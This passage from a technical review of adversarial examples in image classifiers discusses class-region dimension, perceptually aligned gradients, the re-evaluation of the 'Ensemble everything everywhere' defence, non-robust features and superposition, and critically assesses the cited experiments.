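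Salvatore and colleagues ran several controls, but none rules out the possibility that the dimension comes from the noise. They checked how the estimates changed with more samples. The participation ratio levelled off for the CIFAR-10 networks and the robust ImageNet networks, but not for CLIP or the standard ImageNet network, and the nearest-neighbour estimates for the networks' regions kept rising. This check tests the effect of sample size, not of the starting point. They also used a gibberish prompt to try to separate the complexity of a concept from structural artefacts. It gave the same dimension as real concepts, as expected if the dimension comes from the noise.

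The most relevant control started the search from photographs of other classes. The distances from these photographs to the "truck" region were slightly shorter than the distances from noise and correlated strongly with them. Salvatore and colleagues did not compare dimensions in this test. If a standard network's search moves photographs even less than it moves noise, the resulting images must be spread out almost exactly as the photographs were, with a participation ratio far below 3,060. The estimated dimension of the same region would then be a few dozen or 3,060, depending on the starting images.

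This problem also weakens the link between dimension and distance. When the search moves noise only a short way, the samples keep the high dimension of the noise, so the estimate is high whatever the size of the region. The results for the most robust networks are more informative, because the search moves their images a long way and gathers them into far fewer directions.

The comparison with photographs is also flawed because a collection of cat photographs contains only some of the images that people would call a cat. People still recognise a cat under faint noise, so the region they would label "cat" also has full dimension in the mathematical sense. They would also recognise a small cat surrounded by static, and a collection of such pictures would have a participation ratio much higher than 10. A fair comparison would use the same search for both regions, or at least the same tolerance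 for noise.

#### Volume

A region's share of the cube's volume measures its size directly and equals the chance that a random noise image falls inside it. No image can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes, so the regions do not overlap, and with ten classes each region fills at most a tenth of the cube on average. The regions therefore cannot all fill nearly the whole of image space, which is what Salvatore and colleagues suggest a region of 3,060 dimensions does.

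A class's region can be close to most points of the cube without having a large volume. By the concentration theorems for the cube, a region with a thousandth of the volume lies within a distance of about 2.2 of 99% of random points. Volume could therefore explain why noise is close to every class, if the regions are at least that large. It would not explain why photographs are also close to every class, because photographs are very atypical points of the cube. The distances measured from photographs are good evidence that each class is near, but this restates that targeted attacks succeed, and the distances are not evidence that the size of the region is the cause.

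### Whether lower dimension would make a network robust

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become fully robust until their class regions have dimensions as low as those of human concepts, but this is not true in general. One counterexample is a classifier that separates nearly black images from nearly white ones by average brightness. An all-black CIFAR-10 image is 27.7 from the boundary, so the classifier is extremely robust, yet each class region takes up almost half the cube. A search from noise would only brighten or darken the noise a little, and the participation ratio would be about 3,060. The requirement might still hold for harder tasks such as recognising animals, but that needs separate evidence.

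Lowering the dimension is not enough either, because rescaling a network's scores changes its confidence but not its decision boundary. If nine rival classes have equal scores, a probability of 0.9 requires a score margin of ln 81, or about 4.4. If we halve all the scores, only images with an original margin of at least 8.8 remain in the region. The region shrinks and moves away from random noise, but the network is no more robust.

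This matters for the comparison of the 18 networks because robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for standard networks. A typical photograph that a robust network classifies correctly is therefore outside the network's region for that class. This difference in confidence may explain some of the fall in dimension. Researchers could check by setting each network's threshold at its usual confidence on photographs.

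The networks also differ in design, training data and training method, and any of these could affect dimension and robustness separately. Comparing classes within the same network would remove these differences. If the theory is right, attackers should need larger changes to reach a network's low-dimensional classes than its high-dimensional ones.

An earlier study with two of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found a correlation in the opposite direction. It measured regions with a confidence threshold of 50% by taking a training image from another class, choosing a random subspace through it, and searching that subspace for an image of the target class. Two flat sets in general position meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space, as a line and a plane do in three dimensions. So if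 the search needs a subspace of d dimensions to succeed, the region's effective dimension is about 3,072 − d.

For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, the effective dimension was above 3,000 for every class. This estimate does not rely on starting from noise, but it reflects how near each class's region is as well as how large it is. By the √(n/m) rule, a flat boundary 0.25 from an image is only about 1.6 away within a random 72-dimensional subspace, so a search there should easily cross it.

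Across many networks, Fort and colleagues found that higher dimension was associated with better resistance to random noise and to 15 common kinds of image corruption. Wider networks and larger training sets also gave higher dimensions, while training on random labels gave lower ones. The later study concerns adversarial changes and estimates dimension differently, so the two do not strictly contradict each other, but they show that low dimension is not a general sign of a better or more robust classifier.

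Only an experiment that changes the dimension directly can show whether it affects adversarial robustness. One approach is to penalise the spread of each class region during training, keep the network's confidence on photographs fixed, and then attack the network. An easier test uses ensembles. Fort and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities from several separately trained networks lowered the effective dimension, and that larger ensembles lowered it further. If dimension matters as Salvatore and colleagues propose, larger ensembles should also be harder to fool, even if no member has had adversarial training.

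## Perturbation images, predictive features and superposition

An adversarial perturbation, the change an attack makes to a photograph, can itself be viewed as an image. Perturbations look very different for standard and robust networks, and most of the geometric theories can explain why. Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to faint patterns that do help identify a class, or to the way networks store many concepts in few dimensions.

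### What a displayed perturbation shows

To display a perturbation, researchers subtract the original photograph from the altered one, multiply the difference and add it to mid-grey. With a multiplier of 30, a colour value that fell by two steps appears 60 steps below mid-grey. Two perturbations of very different sizes can look equally strong if their multipliers differ.

For a standard network, the perturbation image usually looks like coloured static. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported that the loss gradients of robust networks instead follow edges and other parts of the photograph that people notice, and that large perturbations add recognisable traits of another class. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) reports that when an attacker alters an image to raise the score of a chosen class, a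 standard network generally yields a grainy version of the original, while an adversarially trained one yields an image that resembles the class.

Boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold model both predict this contrast, because less tilt or deeper dimples would turn the shortest path to the boundary towards real images of the other class. The contrast therefore does little to distinguish them. The concentration theorems do not predict how a perturbation looks.

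#### Shapes hidden in the static

Even perturbations that look like static contain some structure. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 200 ImageNet photographs on 270 networks. For each photograph, they used ten slightly noisy copies per network and averaged the 2,700 resulting perturbations. The averages showed clear outlines, such as that of a shark. People who saw only an averaged perturbation picked the photograph's class from a list of 20 with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing.

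The outline is the original object's with the contrast reversed, so adding it to the photograph partly hides the object, an effect Menn and colleagues call masking. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class more often add traits of that class.

Averaging can make a weak pattern look strong. If the static is independent between networks, averaging over 270 of them shrinks it by a factor of about 16 (the square root of 270) and leaves any shared pattern unchanged, so the outline could be a small part of each perturbation. The outline still affects how networks classify images. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the unperturbed photographs correctly, 63.3% after a perturbation from a single network, and 13.2% after an averaged perturbation of the same size.

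Menn and colleagues also applied only the part of the perturbation that covered the object, which reduced accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. Applying only the background part left accuracy above 60%. Changes to the object therefore reduce accuracy more than changes to its surroundings, but this does not show that the visible outline causes the reduction.

### Perceptually aligned gradients

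A network has perceptually aligned gradients if its gradients highlight what people would consider relevant. Kaur and colleagues also found these gradients under randomised smoothing, so these gradients are not unique to adversarial training.

Perceptually aligned gradients and robustness seem to promote each other, but the link is loose. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly to have aligned gradients and found that they became significantly more robust. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that adversarial training with very small perturbations also produces aligned gradients, although the networks are not highly robust.

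Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the alignment by off-manifold robustness, meaning that a network responds less to changes that leave the data manifold than to changes along it. Let g be the gradient of a class's score at an image, and let g_off be its part perpendicular to the manifold. The off-manifold share of the gradient is

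‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

If the parts of the gradient g along and perpendicular to the manifold have lengths 3 and 4, the off-manifold share of its squared length is 16/25, or 0.64. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, this share equals the network's mean squared response to the off-manifold part of the noise divided by its mean squared response to all of the noise. This follows almost directly from the definition of a gradient, because a small change u alters the score by g·u. The theorem therefore does not explain why robust training would reduce the off-manifold part specifically.

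They answer that the off-manifold part can be removed without making the training labels harder to fit. A penalty on ‖g‖² is the sum of a penalty on each part. Reducing the on-manifold part does make the labels harder to fit, because the network needs that part to tell the training images apart. In Melamed and colleagues' networks, a penalty on large weights likewise moved the boundary away in perpendicular directions.

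Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks trained to different degrees of robustness. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder and measured how much the output changed under random noise of a fixed size. Standard networks responded slightly more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As the robustness penalty grew, the off-manifold response fell first, while the on-manifold response stayed about the same. Still stronger penalties also reduced the on-manifold response, and accuracy dropped steeply at the same point.

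The gradients looked most natural between these two extremes. To measure this, Srinivas and colleagues compared each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the picture to make it more typical. They used the internal signals of AlexNet, a standard network, to score the similarity, so the score is only a proxy for human judgement.

Changing an image's background keeps it on the data manifold, but an optimal classifier of cats and dogs would ignore the change if backgrounds were unrelated to the label. Srinivas and colleagues therefore propose that aligned gradients follow a smaller "signal manifold", which contains only the variation that helps to identify the class. They added an irrelevant letter "A" to MNIST digits and then added noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than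 on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

### An interpretable defence with little robustness

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) adopted the working hypothesis that a model will be robust if its adversarial perturbations typically make sense to people. This is the converse of the claim that robust networks have interpretable perturbations.

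Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence gives the network several copies of an image at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Separate classifiers make predictions from the network's intermediate layers. A rule called CrossMax rescales their scores and uses, for each class, one of the highest scores instead of the average, so a large error at one layer cannot decide the answer. Attacks on this network produced recognisable pictures of the target class. Without adversarial training, the reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Adding some adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%.

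In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code. This gives somewhat lower figures on CIFAR-10 than the larger models in the original paper. They then designed attacks specifically for the defence, adding one technique at a time.

| Attack on 100 test images, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
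|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the random settings | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The defence had masked its gradients. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss on a plane with one adversarial and one random axis and found a surface covered in spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the random settings. A cross-section like this would therefore have revealed the problem, which pictures of the perturbations did not show.

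In the first version of the re-evaluation, each stage of the attack mistakenly measured its limit from the previous stage's output, so the changes could accumulate. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports perturbations of up to 160/255, twenty times the limit, and says the defence kept "non-trivial robustness" under properly limited attacks. The figures in the table come from the corrected version and are above the 0% of a standard network but far below the original claim.

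Fort and Lakshminarayanan found in the original paper that even an ordinary pre-trained classifier produces interpretable images if an attacker builds the perturbation by adding patterns at several resolutions. How a perturbation looks therefore depends on the search method as well as the network, which may help explain why the pictures were misleading. An earlier defence, ME-Net, likewise had interpretable gradients but little robustness.

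### Fragile features that predict the class

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed the main rival to purely geometric explanations. They argue that photographs contain patterns that are too faint for people to notice but predict the class, even in new photographs. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change to the image.

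"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

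A small example connects this definition with boundary tilting. Suppose each image is a pair of numbers, the class means are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the two numbers vary around these means with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Both numbers are equally useful as features, with an average of 0.71. Changing each image by a length of 0.2 can lower this average to 0.57 for the first number, but to −0.71 for the second.

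| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy | Distance from a class mean to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | (1, 0.1) | 84% | 1.0 |
| Most accurate | (1, 10) | 92% | 0.20 |

The most accurate classifier here has the same weights as a strongly tilted one in the earlier example. In that example the second number carried no information, so the tilt did not improve accuracy, but here it removes half of the errors. The most accurate boundary can therefore lie close to the data without any overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this problem and prove that training against l2 attacks makes the classifier rely less on the thin directions.

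### The relabelled-data experiment

Their best-known experiment tests whether perturbations contain useful features:

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule such as "the next class in the list".
3. Make a small adversarial change so that the network assigns the image to the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class. A slightly altered dog now has the label "cat", for example, although it still looks like a dog.
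5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
6. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new training set looks mislabelled throughout to a person, yet the network trained on it learned to recognise real photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

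The fixed rule gives lower accuracy but stronger evidence. With random targets, the perturbations might slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, and Gabriel Goh found that this leakage can account for a small part of the accuracy. Under the fixed rule, every dog has the same wrong label, so a network that learned only the visible features would give that label to every dog in the test set and score close to zero.

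Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on perturbed images made for a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits their explanation that adversarial examples transfer between networks because different networks learn the same fragile features from the data.

A second experiment gave weaker support. Ilyas and colleagues built training images that contained mainly the features used by a robust network, and ordinary training on them produced some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues replicated this, their network had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a standard network. At 8/255 it had only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

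#### The dimpled manifold reading

Shamir and colleagues explain the relabelled-data result without fragile features, and say their explanation need not contradict the one that uses them. Their example has two classes, cats and guacamole. The first network's decision boundary passes a distance ε below the cat images and ε above the guacamole images. The attack moves each cat image down by 2ε and each guacamole image up by 2ε, across the boundary, and each image then gets the other class's label.

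In their account, the second network's boundary first clings to this warped sheet of images, then bends to pass ε above the altered cats and ε below the altered guacamole. At the position of a cat, the boundary is then at a height of −ε, as it was in the first network, so the unaltered cat, at height zero, is on the "cat" side.

However, a flat boundary at height zero would separate the altered images just as well, and it would be 2ε from each of them instead of ε. The unaltered photographs would then lie on the boundary, and the network could only guess their classes. The interpretation therefore depends on the claim that training produces the bent boundary instead of the simpler flat one.

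The two explanations differ over where unaltered photographs lie along the adversarial direction. If fragile features exist, photographs of cats are already displaced slightly to one side and photographs of guacamole to the other. In the dimpled manifold explanation, both are at height zero. Researchers could look for this displacement directly, but a stricter test would use the uniform grey border that Haldar and colleagues added to MNIST digits, because the border contains no features. Researchers could take two digits, allow the attack to change only the border, swap the labels and train a new network. This network should still classify most unaltered digits correctly if the dimpled manifold explanation is right, but do no better than chance if the original result depends on fragile features.

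#### Perturbations without features

Some perturbations fool a network without containing useful features. Preetum Nakkiran showed this in 2019 with an attack that fools one network without changing the answers of similar networks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelled-data experiment with such perturbations, the new network scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with the fixed rule, about the same as guessing. They call these adversarial examples "bugs".

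To see how common bugs are under ordinary attacks, they trained four more copies of each network from different starting weights. They measured how much the copies' average output changed between an original image and its altered version, and divided this by the usual difference in output between photographs of the two classes. The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 for which the result was below 0.1. The middle column is for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

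| Attack size | Standard network | SAM | Robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

At the usual perturbation size of 8/255, almost every successful attack on a standard network also affects its copies. Bugs are much more common among the small perturbations that matter for boundary distance. The nearest boundary point may therefore often be specific to one network, and the boundary that all the copies share may be somewhat farther away.

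SAM reduced the number of bugs but did not make the shared features more robust. The average l2 change needed to alter them was 0.38 with or without SAM, and 1.61 after adversarial training.

Bugs are also fragile. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes returned 85.7% of the images deliberately made not to transfer to their original class, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial images. Bugs may lie in narrow misclassified regions, somewhat like the old "pockets", or they may lie just across a broad, flat boundary, where an image would be equally easy to push back.

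### Superposition

Superposition could explain both why features are fragile and why different networks share them. A network represents an image internally as a list of numbers, or a point in a space that usually has far fewer dimensions than image space. Many researchers assume that each concept, or feature, has its own direction in this space. A space of d dimensions has at most d perpendicular directions, but a network can store more than d features if their directions are only almost perpendicular. This is called superposition, and it works well when only a few features are active at a time.

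Suppose an image activates features with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, along directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length one. When the network reads feature j, it gets

a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is called interference. Suppose 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. If an ordinary image activates three of them with a strength of 1, the interference is 0.3, and the network can learn a threshold that ignores it. If an attacker raises all 100 by just 0.05, the interference is 0.5 and passes the threshold. This is the sum of many small effects from the linear argument, with internal features in place of colour values. The perturbation looks like noise because the 100 features have nothing in common except their overlap with feature j.

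#### Interference in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability with a small network that compresses 100 input features into 20 internal signals and then reconstructs the inputs. When most inputs are zero most of the time, the network stores more features than it has signals, which is called superposition. They varied how often the inputs were zero and attacked each network with changes of 10% of the average input length. Networks with more superposition made larger errors under attack, except that errors dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

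They also drew interference graphs, in which each feature is a dot and thicker lines join features that overlap more. In a standard network, an ordinary input involved few of the lines and an adversarial input involved many. In a robust network, the graphs for the two inputs looked similar. On average, features overlapped about twice as much in the standard network as in the robust one. This difference was measured in toy networks that reconstruct their inputs, which have no classes or decision boundary.

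Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first posted in 2025, studied toy classifiers. Each input contains evidence for k classes, and the network must pass it through m internal signals before choosing the class with the most evidence. If w_s and w_t are the directions along which the network reads the original and target classes, and W is the matrix that turns inputs into internal signals, the most effective perturbation is proportional to

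Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

Perturbations found by PGD had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction. This agreement would hold without any superposition, because the network is linear and the formula is its gradient.

The experiments that vary superposition are better evidence. When there were as many signals as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. Robust accuracy was 87.2% for ten classes in five dimensions but 31.0% for six classes in two dimensions, so tight packing lowered robust accuracy more than a large number of classes did.

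Stevinson and colleagues also varied which inputs tended to be active together. Networks arrange their features to limit interference between those that often occur together, so strong correlations lead separately trained networks towards the same arrangement. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, 33% when they came in correlated pairs, and 98% when correlations linked all the classes. This could solve the transfer problem that Shamir and colleagues left open, since the data and not the random starting weights would determine the adversarial directions.

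#### Interference in image networks

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that makes a model classify a truck as a car also raises or lowers the scores of the other eight classes. The researchers predicted these side effects from the overlaps between class directions in the final layer and compared their predictions with the results of actual attacks.

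| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

The prediction works well only when the layer is too narrow, or its signals too compressed, for ten separate class directions. In a network without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 with weak weight decay and 0.79 with very strong weight decay, which compressed the internal signals into about six dimensions. With 100 classes and a layer of width 100, the correlation was 0.34. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are extremely easy to fool even without such compression, so overlap between class directions cannot be the main cause of their vulnerability.

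Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers show that it isn't necessary, since each has a single direction and still had strong adversarial examples when its boundary was tilted.

Superposition in earlier layers could matter more, but nobody knows the true features there. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, which try to describe a network's internal signals as combinations of a few features from a large learned list. They reasoned that more superposition should make the signals harder to reconstruct. On ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed the signals of robust ResNet-18 networks more accurately than those of a standard one, and the more robust the network, the more accurate the reconstruction. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation except less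 superposition, but signals that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, even if their features overlapped just as much.

They also counted the active features. In the last part of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while the single-step fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. Interference predicts an increase for PGD, but the increase may also have occurred because PGD images are unlike anything the autoencoder saw in training. Counting the active features in photographs with random noise of the same size would help to separate the two explanations.
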